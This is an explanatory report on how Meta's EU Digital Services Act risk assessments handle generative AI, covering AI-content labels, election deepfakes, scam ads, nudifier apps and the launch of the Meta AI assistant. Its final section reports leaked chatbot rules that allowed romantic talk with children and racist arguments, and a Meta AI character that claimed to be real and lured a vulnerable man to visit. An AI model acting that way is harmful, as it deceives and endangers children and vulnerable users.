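# Generative AI in Meta's Digital Services Act Risk Assessments for Facebook and Instagram

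## What the Digital Services Act requires and how Meta builds its reports

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to "very large online platforms", services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. The Commission designated Facebook and Instagram in April 2023. Since then, their owner, Meta, has had to assess each service every year for "systemic risks", reduce the risks it finds, pay an outside auditor to check the work, and publish the results.

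Generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) bears on these duties because people post AI-made content on Facebook and Instagram, and because Meta has built its own assistant, Meta AI, into both. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law lists systemic risks by harm, not by technology. How much an outsider can learn about generative AI from Meta's reports therefore depends a good deal on how Meta chose to organise them.

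### The yearly cycle

Article 34 requires the assessment. A platform must look for risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service, or from the way people use it, and must weigh how severe and how probable each one is. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as free expression and privacy
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
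- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Article 34(2) also requires the platform to consider five features of its service, which Meta calls "influencing factors": its recommender systems and other relevant algorithms, its content moderation, its terms and conditions and how it enforces them, its advertising systems, and its data practices. An influencing factor is a cause of harm rather than a harm itself. For example, if a recommender system shows a faked video of a candidate to millions of people, the harm belongs to the elections group, and the recommender is part of the reason the harm is large.

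Article 35 covers the next step, "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures". *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a study from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, gives the main options as changes to platform design, recommender systems, default settings, policies and enforcement. Article 35 also lists one measure specifically for synthetic media, which is to prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that people could mistake for real.

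Article 37 then requires the platform to pay for an independent audit of its compliance. In Meta's first published audit, the auditor gave no conclusion on most of Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating Meta on those points. Under Article 42, the platform must send its assessment to the Commission and its national regulator (Ireland's, in Meta's case) as soon as the assessment is complete. It must publish the assessment, the audit report and its response to the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, which is why a report that Meta dates to August comes out in November.

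In addition to its yearly assessment, a platform must separately assess any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on systemic risks before deploying it. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024), a guide from the research project DSA Observatory, gives the best-known example, in which TikTok withdrew its TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU after the Commission opened proceedings over a missing assessment of this kind. Albert also noted that it was unclear at the time whether platforms would publish these ad hoc assessments separately, include them in the annual reports, or do neither. This matters for AI assistants, which can launch in the middle of a reporting year. At one point, Meta had still not filed the assessment of its AI feature, and the Commission expected it "shortly", according to *Meta yet to file AI chatbot risk assessment report*, from the regulatory news service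 MLex.

### Which reports exist

Meta publishes the documents in its Transparency Center, on a page titled *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*. The page lists separate risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram, along with the audits and Meta's responses to them. It lists Threads, Messenger and Instagram Direct under a different heading, for services that are not very large online platforms. The yearly assessment duty does not apply to them as separate services.

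The first assessment Meta published was not the first it carried out, which makes the numbering of the reports confusing. Nineteen of the 25 designated services published assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024. Albert found that most of them released the assessment for September 2022 to August 2023, which was already more than a year old. Meta released only its 2023–24 assessment. That was arguably more useful, since a Commission representative later told a workshop that platforms should publish their most recent assessment.

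| Meta's assessment | Completed | Published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2023 | Not part of the November 2024 release |
| Second | 2024 | Late November 2024 |
| Third | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Fourth | 2026 | By 1 December 2026 |

So when one commentator writes about the "second" published set and another about "year 3", both usually mean the reports of August 2025.

Meta has published at least part of its 2026 set of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) links to the Facebook report, in which Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors. Two days later, the European Commission referred to Meta's "first four annual risk assessment reports" in a press release about scam advertisements, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).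 There are four only if the 2023 assessment is counted.

The Facebook and Instagram reports published in 2024 were each around 90 pages long. Albert saw redactions in the reports from TikTok and X but none in most of the others, and added that outsiders could not tell whether the Commission had received a fuller text. In *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*, an analysis for two European civil society groups, Reich and Calabrese (2025) understood the public versions to be very close to those the Commission received.

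### From four groups of risk to 122 ratings

*Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) is the most detailed published analysis of the 2024 reports. It describes Meta's method as follows.

1. Meta splits the four groups of Article 34 into seven systemic risks and adds an eighth of its own, "deceptive and misleading".
2. It matches these to 19 "problem areas". Most problem areas correspond to one or a few of Meta's Community Standards, the rules on what people may post. The exceptions are "disinformation", "misinformation" and "voice and free expression".
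3. Within the problem areas it identifies 122 individual risks.
4. It scores each of the 122 twice. The inherent risk is the level before Meta's existing controls count, and the residual risk is the level once they do.
5. It considers the five influencing factors.

The report surveys Meta's moderation systems and tools, and then, in its longest part, covers the problem areas one by one. For each area, Meta describes its policies, the related systemic risk, the trends it foresaw for 2024, its mitigation efforts, and where those efforts are limited or could improve. A list of the past year's improvements follows.

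The difference between the two scores is in effect Meta's own estimate of how much its controls achieve. The estimate is imprecise because nobody has observed Facebook without moderation in recent years, so the inherent score has to describe a hypothetical platform. Google, which uses the same pair of ratings, conceded in its own report that this step is "necessarily theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", and Meta faces the same difficulty. Outsiders also cannot recompute the ratings, because the scoring rules are not fully explained. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed reports from five platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) credits the platforms with listing their criteria for severity, but finds that they do not explain their benchmarks or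 what level of risk they consider acceptable.

The August 2025 report keeps this design but has more problem areas. Chapman and Steinberg count 22, along with the same eight systemic risk areas. They do not compare the 2025 total with 2024, so it does not show which areas are new. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) describes some of the changes. Meta renamed "hate speech" as "hateful conduct", in line with a change to its content rules. It also dropped the separate section on disinformation and moved the subject into "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for networks of accounts that mislead people about who is behind them. Since one of the 19 old areas was merged into another and the total still rose to 22, Meta must have created or split off at least four areas.

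### Where generative AI sits

Generative AI was not one of the 19 problem areas in 2024. I infer this from Bernard's description, in which 16 of the areas track Meta's content rules, which sort posts by the harm they do rather than the tool that made them, and the other three are the exceptions named above. Generative AI was not a separate influencing factor either, because Meta took its five factors from Article 34(2). That leaves the individual problem areas, where Meta can mention AI as a trend that makes a known harm worse, or describe a measure against it. Consistent with this, when Meta (2024) released the reports, it cited "new measures to counter potential risks posed by Generative AI content" as an example of the past year's work, so it discussed AI as part of its account of mitigation.

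The 2025 reports seem not to have changed this. Across the large platforms, Bernard found "surprisingly little new material on generative AI risks as a whole", with Google as the exception. The reports discussed generative AI in connection with specific risks, such as "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and false depictions of public figures, including in scams. Meta's report therefore probably did not add a new problem area for AI, though Bernard was describing the platforms as a group.

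The published evidence for 2026 is broader still. Scott and Jahangir write that most companies rated AI as an emerging threat in 2025, and that generative AI has since become part of how firms assess risk across all harms. If this holds for Meta, AI is now a cross-cutting theme, which can appear under every problem area without having its own row in the table of ratings.

Because generative AI has no line of its own, a reader who wants to know how serious Meta considers it, or how far Meta's measures reduce the danger, has to rely on the prose. Some of the 122 individual risks may well concern AI-made content, but Meta combines them into a rating for a whole problem area, which hides the share that AI contributes. For example, if Meta rated fraud as high before controls and medium after them two years running, a reader couldn't tell from the ratings whether AI-made scam advertisements had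 doubled while Meta's detection of them improved, or whether neither had happened.

Well-being and recommender systems also cut across problem areas, and both have a clearer place in the reports. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) says Meta treats physical and mental well-being as relevant to several risk areas, but criticizes it for not meaningfully considering how its own product features could encourage harmful use. Article 34 names well-being, so Meta has to address it somewhere. The reports discuss recommender systems separately as an influencing factor, and Meta concedes there that its own account recommendations could "connect bad actors to minors", which is a risk that comes from its product.

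Meta currently neither gives generative AI its own risk rating nor treats it as an influencing factor, although the law leaves room for the latter. Article 34(2) covers recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", which easily includes an assistant that composes answers for users. Treating Meta AI as an influencing factor would not give it a rating, but it would require Meta to discuss how the assistant affects each kind of harm.

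The method also suits AI content that users upload much better than content that Meta's own assistant produces. Meta opened its 2024 assessment of Facebook by stating that risks arise "when users share policy violating content or engage in policy violating behaviour". A faked nude that someone uploads fits this exactly, because it breaks a rule that belongs to a problem area with a rating. Bad medical advice from Meta's assistant fits poorly, since no user has broken any rule.

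Google's reports show that a platform can build the list differently. In the report that Bernard reviewed in 2024, Google divided Article 34 into 40 specific risks. Almost half concerned the design and functioning of its services, with some attention to AI systems that do not work as expected. In 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir, Google added risks about people who turn to AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Risks listed this way can be scored. However, the report that Bernard read had no table of scores for its 40 risks, whereas Meta published ratings by problem area.

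### Two platforms, nearly one text

Meta files separate reports for Facebook and Instagram, but in 2024 Bernard found them "essentially word-for-word identical", apart from terminology, statistics and passages about Groups, which only Facebook has. Reich and Calabrese independently called the Instagram report "largely a replica". The two reports' inherent or residual ratings differed in 3 of the 19 problem areas, so Bernard concludes that Meta must have calculated them separately for each platform.

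The Facebook and Instagram reports differ in a few other ways. The Instagram report includes Limits, an anti-harassment tool that lets users temporarily block whole groups of other users. It also lists one more area for improvement, the demotion in search results of accounts that focus on suicide and self-injury.

The Facebook and Instagram reports still shared text in 2025. ECNL quotes a long sentence from each about how content moderation can go wrong, beginning with "over-enforcement of non-policy-violating content", and the two are nearly identical. Some overlap is reasonable because the platforms share the same content rules and most of the same controls, but it is harder to defend for generative AI. Reich and Calabrese point out that Instagram depends on images and on creators and celebrities, and that its users are younger. A convincing fake photograph or celebrity endorsement seems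 likely to do the most damage in those conditions.

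## AI-made content posted on Facebook and Instagram

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission questioned Meta about generative AI several months before Meta finished its 2024 reports. On 14 March 2024 it sent formal requests for information under the DSA to eight large platforms and search engines, including Facebook and Instagram. It asked how they were dealing with chatbots that state falsehoods, viral deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video, usually of real people), and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. It also asked for their risk assessments of generative AI's effects on elections, illegal content, gender-based violence, minors and several other subjects. The answers on elections were due by 5 April, two months before the European Parliament election.

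On 26 March the Commission followed up with guidelines on elections. It recommended that platforms clearly label AI-made content, adapt their terms and conditions to cover it, and enforce those terms. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that departs from them has to show the Commission that its own measures are equally effective. The Commission also recommended a review after each election, and Meta now publishes post-election reports that refer to the guidelines.

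The legal basis for the labels is Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA, a measure on marking synthetic media. It covers images, audio and video that noticeably resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic to a viewer. Platforms should mark such items prominently and give users an easy way to indicate them. The test is whether the item deceives, so the measure covers a convincing edit made without AI but not an obvious AI cartoon. It is one of eleven measures that the DSA suggests "where applicable", so a platform without such labels hasn't automatically broken the law, but it needs other measures that adequately reduce the risks.

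### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 reports

The clearest change concerns disinformation, which had its own section in 2024. In that section, Meta explained that false content is hard to identify directly, so it relied more on other signals, such as how accounts behave, how fast a post spreads, and whether people comment that they don't believe it. In 2025, Meta moved the subject under coordinated inauthentic behaviour and removed a sentence that distinguished misinformation from disinformation. Bernard compared the texts and noticed that Meta had also added a caveat that society has no consensus on what misinformation is. Meta still listed labels, media literacy and fact-checking as measures, but put less emphasis on fact-checking.

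Meta mostly identifies coordinated inauthentic behaviour without looking at the content, so it can take down a network of fake accounts without recognising any deepfakes they post. However, the signals it uses are little help when a political party, a newspaper or a real supporter posts a deepfake openly. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change in how the platforms treated elections between the two published sets of risk assessments.

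In its preliminary findings of December 2026, the European Commission named AI-made impersonations of public figures as a scam tactic that Meta had not sufficiently assessed, including in 2025. It added that the risk of scam advertisements had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual reports.

Bernard does not say which platforms added new material on nudifier apps, but Meta had an obvious reason to do so. In June 2025, two months before completing its assessment, Meta sued the company behind the CrushAI app for repeatedly advertising on its platforms.

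The evidence on child sexual abuse material is thinner, and Bernard mentions no AI-related risk in this area for either year. The 2024 detail he singled out was a tactic unrelated to AI, in which attackers deliberately shared known abuse images to get a target's account disabled and take over the accounts linked to it.

He mentions none for hateful content either, but Meta loosened its rules on such content in early 2025, allowing more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and trans people. It wrote in the 2025 reports that it had assessed the risks beforehand and put "reasonable, proportionate, and effective mitigations" in place. Since Meta applies the same rules to AI-made and human-made posts, the looser rules presumably cover AI-made images and videos too. An AI info label would tell people how someone made such a post, which isn't what makes it harmful.

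### How the mitigations work

Meta relies first on its ordinary content rules. In its *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet 2*, Meta promised to remove content that breaks them "whether it was created by AI or a person". Some false content, however, breaks none of these rules. Until July 2024, Meta removed some AI-made videos that made people appear to say things they hadn't said. It then stopped removing content on that ground alone and switched to labelling it, following advice from its Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its moderation decisions.

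Two things trigger an AI info label on an ordinary post. Meta may find a technical marker that the AI tool left in the file, using standards that several AI companies share. Or the person posting may disclose the use of AI, which Meta requires for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. The label has changed several times:

| When | What Meta changed |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Began labelling images, video and audio "Made with AI" |
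| July 2024 | Renamed the label "AI info", after photographers complained that it appeared on lightly retouched photos |
| September 2024 | Moved the label into the post's menu when AI had only edited the content, and kept it visible on fully generated content |
| First half of 2025 | Began extending labels to video ads made with its own AI tools |

In its report under the EU's disinformation code, which is separate from the risk assessments, Meta described the September change as a way to "better reflect the extent of AI used". The change is a sensible response to the photographers, but it fits Article 35(1)(k) badly. A common kind of deepfake uses AI to alter the lips and voice in real footage. If Meta's systems classify this as an edit, the label appears only in a menu that few people open, although the video deceives viewers as much as a fully generated one would.

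In the same election fact sheet, Meta wrote that it may add a more prominent label where it sees a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" about something important. This test is much closer to the DSA's, but Meta decides case by case whether to apply it.

From January 2024, Meta separately required advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made or digitally altered content in ads about politics, elections or social issues, and it displayed the disclosure on the ad. In October 2025, Meta stopped accepting ads on these topics in the EU, so the disclosure rule should no longer apply to any ads there.

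The newer labels for ads apply automatically when an advertiser uses Meta's own generative tools. According to Meta's disinformation-code report for the first half of 2025, they appear on videos that the tools created or significantly edited. Meta's report for the second half of the year places the label in the three-dot menu or, if the ad includes a photorealistic AI-made person, beside the word "Sponsored", where it is more visible. Scam ads that show a fake politician made with another company's software do not get these automatic labels.

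Detection is the weak point of the labels, because a screen recording usually strips out the marker and a person who wants to deceive won't disclose that they used AI. As an indication of the scale of the task, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-made in the year to March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform.

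Meta can also detect harmful content without recognising that it is AI-made. It matches uploads against banks of images it has already removed, and runs classifiers, models that estimate whether a new post breaks a rule. In March 2025 it also extended a facial recognition system to the EU. The system compares faces in suspected scam ads with the profile photos of public figures who have opted in. However, Meta wrote in its 2025 reports that it cannot use its classifiers for harmful content in Facebook Groups "due to legal restrictions".

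Fact-checking is the only measure on Meta's list that tells users that a post is false. Meta pays independent organisations to investigate and rate posts. If they rate a post false, Meta shows it to fewer people, attaches a warning, and notifies anyone who tries to share it, but does not remove it. Meta then applies the rating to matching posts. Over about six months, it used 150,000 fact-checking articles to label roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the EU, or about 230 posts per article. These figures come from *Recurrent and prominent systemic risks in the EU* (2026), a working paper that the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) submitted to the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services.

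Media literacy is the slowest of the measures. Before the 2024 European election, Meta worked with EFCSN on a campaign to teach people to spot AI-made content. Such campaigns may help people who see an unlabelled fake, but advice on what to look for goes out of date as fakes improve.

### A faked candidate, step by step

Suppose that three days before an election, a Facebook page posts a realistic fake video of a candidate admitting to taking bribes. Meta's measures would apply roughly as follows.

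1. **Rule.** Meta removes false claims about when, where or how to vote, and pages that impersonate somebody. An invented confession on a page that does not hide who runs it breaks neither rule, so the video probably stays up.
2. **Detection.** Meta checks the file for a marker. If the uploader has removed it and discloses nothing, Meta has to rely on the signals in its 2024 reports. A sudden burst of sharing would still show up. Comments expressing disbelief are less reliable, because a good fake produces fewer of them.
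3. **Label.** If Meta detects the AI, it adds an AI info label, visibly or in the menu depending on whether it counts the video as generated or edited. It may choose the more prominent label instead, since an election is clearly a matter of importance.
4. **Fact-check.** A fact-checker can rate the video as altered, and Meta then reduces its reach and labels matching copies. The fact-checker has three days to find it, investigate and publish. Meta generally exempts politicians' own posts from fact-checking, so this step may fail if a rival candidate posted the video.
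5. **Residual rating.** Meta publishes no residual rating for faked videos of candidates, only one for the whole problem area, so the rating cannot show whether the first four steps worked. In 2024 that area would have been misinformation or disinformation. In 2025 the video would count as coordinated inauthentic behaviour if a network of fake accounts had spread it, and most likely as misinformation if not.

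A real case in Ireland resembled this example. Days before the presidential election of October 2025, an AI-made video imitating a bulletin from the public broadcaster RTÉ falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It circulated on Facebook before Meta removed it. Removing this video was easier to justify than removing an invented confession, because it imitated a real broadcaster's news and gave voters false information about who was standing.

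### Evidence from elections

Meta's main argument that its measures are sufficient is based on the major elections of 2024. GovTech reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's apps during those elections. Meta concluded that the volumes "remained low" and that its existing policies had been enough.

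The figure is evidence against the more dramatic predictions for 2024, but it is a limited measure of risk. It leaves out every fake that no fact-checker rated. It also counts items rather than views, although one widely seen fake can matter more in an election than many obscure ones.

Meta's 2024 figure is also too old to describe 2026. By December 2025, 16 percent of fact-checking articles in Europe dealt with AI-related content, the highest share recorded in the European Digital Media Observatory's surveys, which EFCSN cites. Meta's percentage covers political topics on its own apps worldwide, while the Observatory's covers articles on every subject and platform in Europe, so the gap between them overstates the growth.

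Hungary, which voted in April 2026, is the best-documented recent case. The fact-checking site Lakmusz, an EFCSN member, found obscure Facebook pages spreading AI-made videos that stoked fear of war and implied that the EU's support for Ukraine would make Hungarians suffer. In December 2025, it had also reported that county newspapers' Facebook pages were using AI-made posts to show the opposition leader Péter Magyar in some odd situation almost every day since paid ads had ended. Meta's approach to coordinated inauthentic behaviour might not catch these posts, because a newspaper that posts under its own name is not pretending to be somebody else.

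Paid political content also continued to appear despite the ban. Lakmusz found that 14 candidates of the governing party, Fidesz, placed 181 ads in January 2026, and that Meta classified only 19 as political and allowed the other 162, or 90 percent. EFCSN does not say how many used AI, but Meta's disclosure rule for AI in political ads depends on the same classification, so an ad that Meta fails to recognise as political escapes both the ban and the disclosure rule.

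These cases show that AI-made political content gets through, but not how often Meta stops it. Fact-checkers look for failures, and EFCSN's members also have a financial interest, since Meta pays many of them. Their evidence for fact-checking is still fairly good. EFCSN cites an experimental study in which warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent and sharing by 24.7 percent. Meta reports that people abandoned 53 to 62 percent of attempts to reshare fact-checked content, but this figure is less informative without the percentage they abandon when there is no warning. Neither result applies to AI info labels, which don't indicate whether a post is true.

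For 2026, Meta reduced the maximum number of fact-checks it pays for in Europe by about 25 percent on average, according to reports that EFCSN cites. In the United States, it has replaced fact-checking with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections and Meta publishes those that people with differing views rate as helpful. Only about 900 notes became visible there in the first six months. On X, which uses a similar system, notes appear an average of 65.7 hours after the post, and with that delay a note in the example above would appear a few hours before the polls opened.

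### Evidence from scam advertisements

The case against Meta's measures is stronger for scams than for elections. The Commission found that millions of scam ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The AI-made ones show a public figure who appears to have profited from an investment, and they link to a fraudulent page that asks for payment details. Greece Fact Check, which has official status under the DSA to report illegal content, sent Meta 4,177 different links between late March and the end of December 2025. Most were sponsored posts, almost all of them financial or medical scams, and the organisation told EFCSN that it could have reported more with more staff. A study for Austria's regulator also concluded that scam ads on the two platforms are a systemic risk, according to MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says*.

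None of these sources gives the share of scam ads that use AI, but EFCSN's examples show how scammers use it. The British fact-checkers Full Fact found a surge of accounts on Facebook and other platforms in which AI-made doctors sold weight-loss patches. The news agency AFP warned of AI-made images of elderly craftspeople used to sell cheap products from China as "handmade". Facial recognition would not catch the second kind of scam, because the people in the images do not exist.

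Removing one fake also does little if the account comes back. The profile behind an AI-made news report featuring a Czech cardiologist was active again and still posting manipulated content, according to a blog post published by Loyola University Chicago. The Commission similarly found that Meta had failed to put in place or adapt measures against fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. Its suggested remedies, such as verifying advertisers' identities and exchanging warnings with banks, would work equally well on scams made without AI. This approach seems right, since a scammer can replace a fake video in minutes but would find it harder to replace a verified identity.

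Meta did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the Commission's findings, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*. A year earlier, it had defended its record when Reuters reported on internal documents about its income from fraudulent ads. Meta said then that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent worldwide in 18 months. The Commission found Meta's tools for reporting these ads inadequate, so the fall in reports may not mean that users saw fewer of them.

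### Evidence on sexual images

Meta's figures on nudifier apps raise a similar difficulty. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 344,000 ads for these apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026, and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies. That is about 3,700 ads a day, which shows serious enforcement but also that advertisers kept trying on a large scale months after the CrushAI lawsuit. The figures don't include how many people saw the ads before Meta removed them. They also don't cover the fake nudes that people make with the apps, which are separate posts that Meta has to find one at a time.

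Meta can use matching to find pictures it has seen before, but a nudifier produces a new picture each time, so Meta needs a classifier or a user's report to find it. The same applies to AI-made sexual images of children. The Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es (2026) warned the Commission and the Board about AI-made videos that sexualise children, and reported that they still find illegal content on platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. They do not say in their summary that the videos of children were on Facebook. If the videos were in a Facebook Group, the legal restriction on classifiers could force Meta to rely on users' reports, although a separate EU regulation of 2021 allowed some scanning for child abuse material.

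## Meta AI, the assistant built into the platforms

Meta AI is a chatbot that people can open from inside Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta also offers "AI characters", chatbots with a name and a personality, some made by Meta and some by users. Unlike a deepfake that somebody uploads, which Meta has to find and judge, a bad answer from Meta AI comes from Meta's own product, usually in a private conversation that no other user can see or report.

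### The launch in the EU

Meta released the assistant in the United States in September 2023, in India in June 2024 and in the United Kingdom that October. It had planned to expand in Europe in summer 2024. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises how Meta handles personal data in the EU, told it to postpone because Meta planned to train its models on the data of adult Facebook and Instagram users. Kroet reports in *Meta's AI tool still not cleared for use by EU Commission* that Meta blamed "regulatory unpredictability".

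Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025 as a text chat, without the image generation offered in the American version. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data, which dealt with the privacy objection for the time being but did not address the DSA. It began training on adults' public posts that May.

A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that "certain aspects" of Meta AI fall under the DSA and that the Commission was waiting for Meta's risk assessment. Stieffatre reported in *Meta rolls out new artificial intelligence functionalities in EU* that the Commission had not yet received any information. Meta still had not submitted the assessment on 2 June, more than two months after the launch. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, told a member of the European Parliament that it would arrive "shortly" and that the Commission would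 then check whether Meta complied, according to MLex's *Meta to submit AI chatbot risk assessment 'shortly,' EU's Virkunnen says* (2025).

It is unclear whether or when Meta filed after that. In May 2026, the list of reports in Meta's Transparency Center had no heading for ad hoc assessments. Meta might have included its assessment of the assistant in a yearly report, or the Commission might hold an unpublished copy.

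A member of the public can ask the Commission for such a document, but this can take a long time. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) concerns a refused request for a large social media platform's 2023 assessment. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration. The complaint dates from September 2024 and the final decision from May 2026.

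### Did the assessment have to come first?

The DSA requires platforms to assess a feature before launch only if the feature is "likely to have a critical impact". News reports about Meta AI often described a lower threshold. Kroet and Stieffatre wrote that platforms must submit an assessment before deploying new functions, and MLex wrote that they must do so for features that "could significantly affect their risk profile". The DSA does not define "critical".

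The DSA also doesn't require platforms to get the Commission's approval before a launch, despite the words "not cleared for use" in Kroet's headline. Meta could lawfully launch Meta AI once it had done any assessment that the law required.

There are three main arguments that Meta AI did not need one:

- **The bar is high.** Europeans could already use ChatGPT and similar products, so a text chatbot inside Facebook arguably added little. This argument is weak, because Article 34 concerns the risks of the platform itself. If Facebook starts giving users medical advice, its own risks change even if other companies' chatbots give the same advice.
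- **The DSA is about user content.** Much of the law deals with material that users store on a platform and spread to the public, and a private answer from Meta's software is neither. But Article 34 also covers risks from a service's own design, and so from an assistant built into it.
- **The chats may happen elsewhere.** Since the yearly duty does not apply to Messenger or Instagram Direct as separate services, Meta could argue that a teenager's conversation with Meta AI in an Instagram inbox falls outside it. This is the most serious of the three, and it may be part of what the Commission meant by "certain aspects". It works less well where people open the assistant from Facebook's or Instagram's own search bar.

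The main reasons for an assessment are the assistant's reach and novelty. Meta made it available to a very large number of people at once, and the company's existing controls mostly search for bad posts by users. A year before the launch, the Commission had also asked Meta about chatbots that state falsehoods, so Meta had notice that the regulator saw them as a systemic risk.

The Commission's treatment of X supports this side. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into Grok, the assistant built into X, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people. One question is whether X carried out an ad hoc assessment and sent it to the Commission before deploying Grok's features. The Commission therefore seems to accept that a built-in assistant can meet the "critical impact" test. But Grok's image tools posed a more obvious danger than a text chat, so the case does not settle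 the matter for the product Meta launched in March 2025.

Meta took no public position on the threshold. Its spokesperson told Kroet that it had been "fully transparent with the European Commission on the launch of Meta AI" and was "confident in our compliance". This statement is consistent with two explanations. Meta may have decided that the assistant would not have a critical impact, in which case it did not have to complete an assessment before the launch. Or it may have completed one internally and not yet sent it, although the DSA requires platforms to send assessments without undue delay, and a ten-week wait is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

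The Commission could have pressed Meta harder. In April 2024, it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its assessment of the TikTok Lite rewards programme, and opened proceedings five days after the demand. With Meta AI, it was still waiting in June for a document that it apparently thought the law required Meta to have in March.

### What the Commission has done since

The Commission has acted on Meta AI mostly under laws other than the DSA. In October 2025, Meta banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only one there. In March 2026, it let rivals back in for a fee. The European Commission (2026) concluded that the ban was, at first sight, an abuse of a dominant position, and that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. Because the case concerns competition, restoring rivals' access would give WhatsApp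 users more chatbots to choose from but would not make Meta AI safer.

In July 2026, Virkkunen said the Commission was "monitoring" an incognito mode for AI chats in WhatsApp, according to MLex's *WhatsApp's AI incognito mode under 'monitoring' for possible EU AI Act breach* (2026). The mode makes past conversations disappear immediately, and Virkkunen said EU rules do not explicitly forbid this. The mode protects privacy, but if Meta keeps no record of a conversation, neither Meta nor an auditor can later check what the chatbot told a user in distress.

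The Commission's 2026 preliminary findings against Meta under the DSA concern children under 13, addictive design and scam advertisements. The Commission may examine the assistant later. MLex reported that Prabhat Agarwal, the Commission director responsible for online platforms, named generative AI as a key issue for DSA enforcement in 2026.

### What Meta's own reports contain

Meta completed its third annual assessment in August 2025, five months after the launch, making it the natural place to discuss the assistant. Published analyses of the Facebook and Instagram reports mention no risk or safeguard specific to Meta AI or to AI characters. Bernard does not mention the assistant. Chapman and Steinberg list Meta's main safeguards for minors and recommender systems, none of which is about chatbots.

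This is weak evidence that Meta left the subject out, because both works are selective. An omission also would not prove that Meta had no safeguards. Chapman and Steinberg point out, for example, that Meta offers reminders to take a break but does not mention them in its risk assessment.

The safeguards they do list give some idea of how well Meta's usual controls would carry over to an assistant:

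| Safeguard in the 2025 reports | Would it help with a chatbot? |
| --- | --- |
| More private default settings for users under 16 | Hardly. They limit contact with strangers, and the chatbot belongs to Meta |
| Detection of suspicious accounts, and tools to block users | No, for the same reason |
| Limits on how advertisers can target minors | No |
| Tools for reporting content that breaks the rules | Partly, if the user recognises the answer as harmful |
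| Parental supervision and screen-time tools | Yes, if they cover chats with AI |
| Rules on what Meta recommends to users | Only if Meta applies similar rules to the chatbot's answers |

Most of these controls protect users from other users. This fits Chapman and Steinberg's finding that the reports emphasise exposure to harmful user content and cover only a small selection of risks from the platform's design. A proper assessment of Meta AI would need different entries, such as how often the assistant gives dangerous advice, whether it recognises a user in crisis, and whether it presents itself as human.

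The published evidence on the 2026 reports does not fill the gap. Scott and Jahangir discuss how platforms now treat generative AI, but their examples come from Google, X, AliExpress and TikTok. The X example shows that a platform can write about AI at length and still say little about its own assistant. X acknowledged that AI lowers the cost of "synthetic intimate imagery", but treated this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere, while it was under investigation over images made with Grok.

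Meta publishes one other kind of document about its AI for the EU. Its Transparency Center has a heading for reports under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise the content used to train them. These summaries are relevant to the dispute that delayed the launch, but they do not cover how the assistant behaves.

### The leaked rules for chatbots

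Much more detailed evidence about Meta's chatbots has come from outside the DSA. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what its chatbots could say. According to Guilford's (2025) summary of the Reuters report in *Facebook teaches early lesson in unbounded AI risk*, the rules had explicitly allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" or to make racist arguments.

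Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The document shows that a written control can itself be the problem, because even perfect enforcement of a chatbot's rules won't prevent romantic talk with a child if the rules permit it. This is a difficulty for Meta's residual risk ratings. The document doesn't show how often chatbots had such conversations.

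On the same day, Reuters reported the death of a retired man with cognitive difficulties, who fell on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta AI character that had assured him it was real and invited him to visit. The conversation also illustrates the gap in coverage described above, since it took place on Messenger and even a thorough assessment of Facebook might leave it out.

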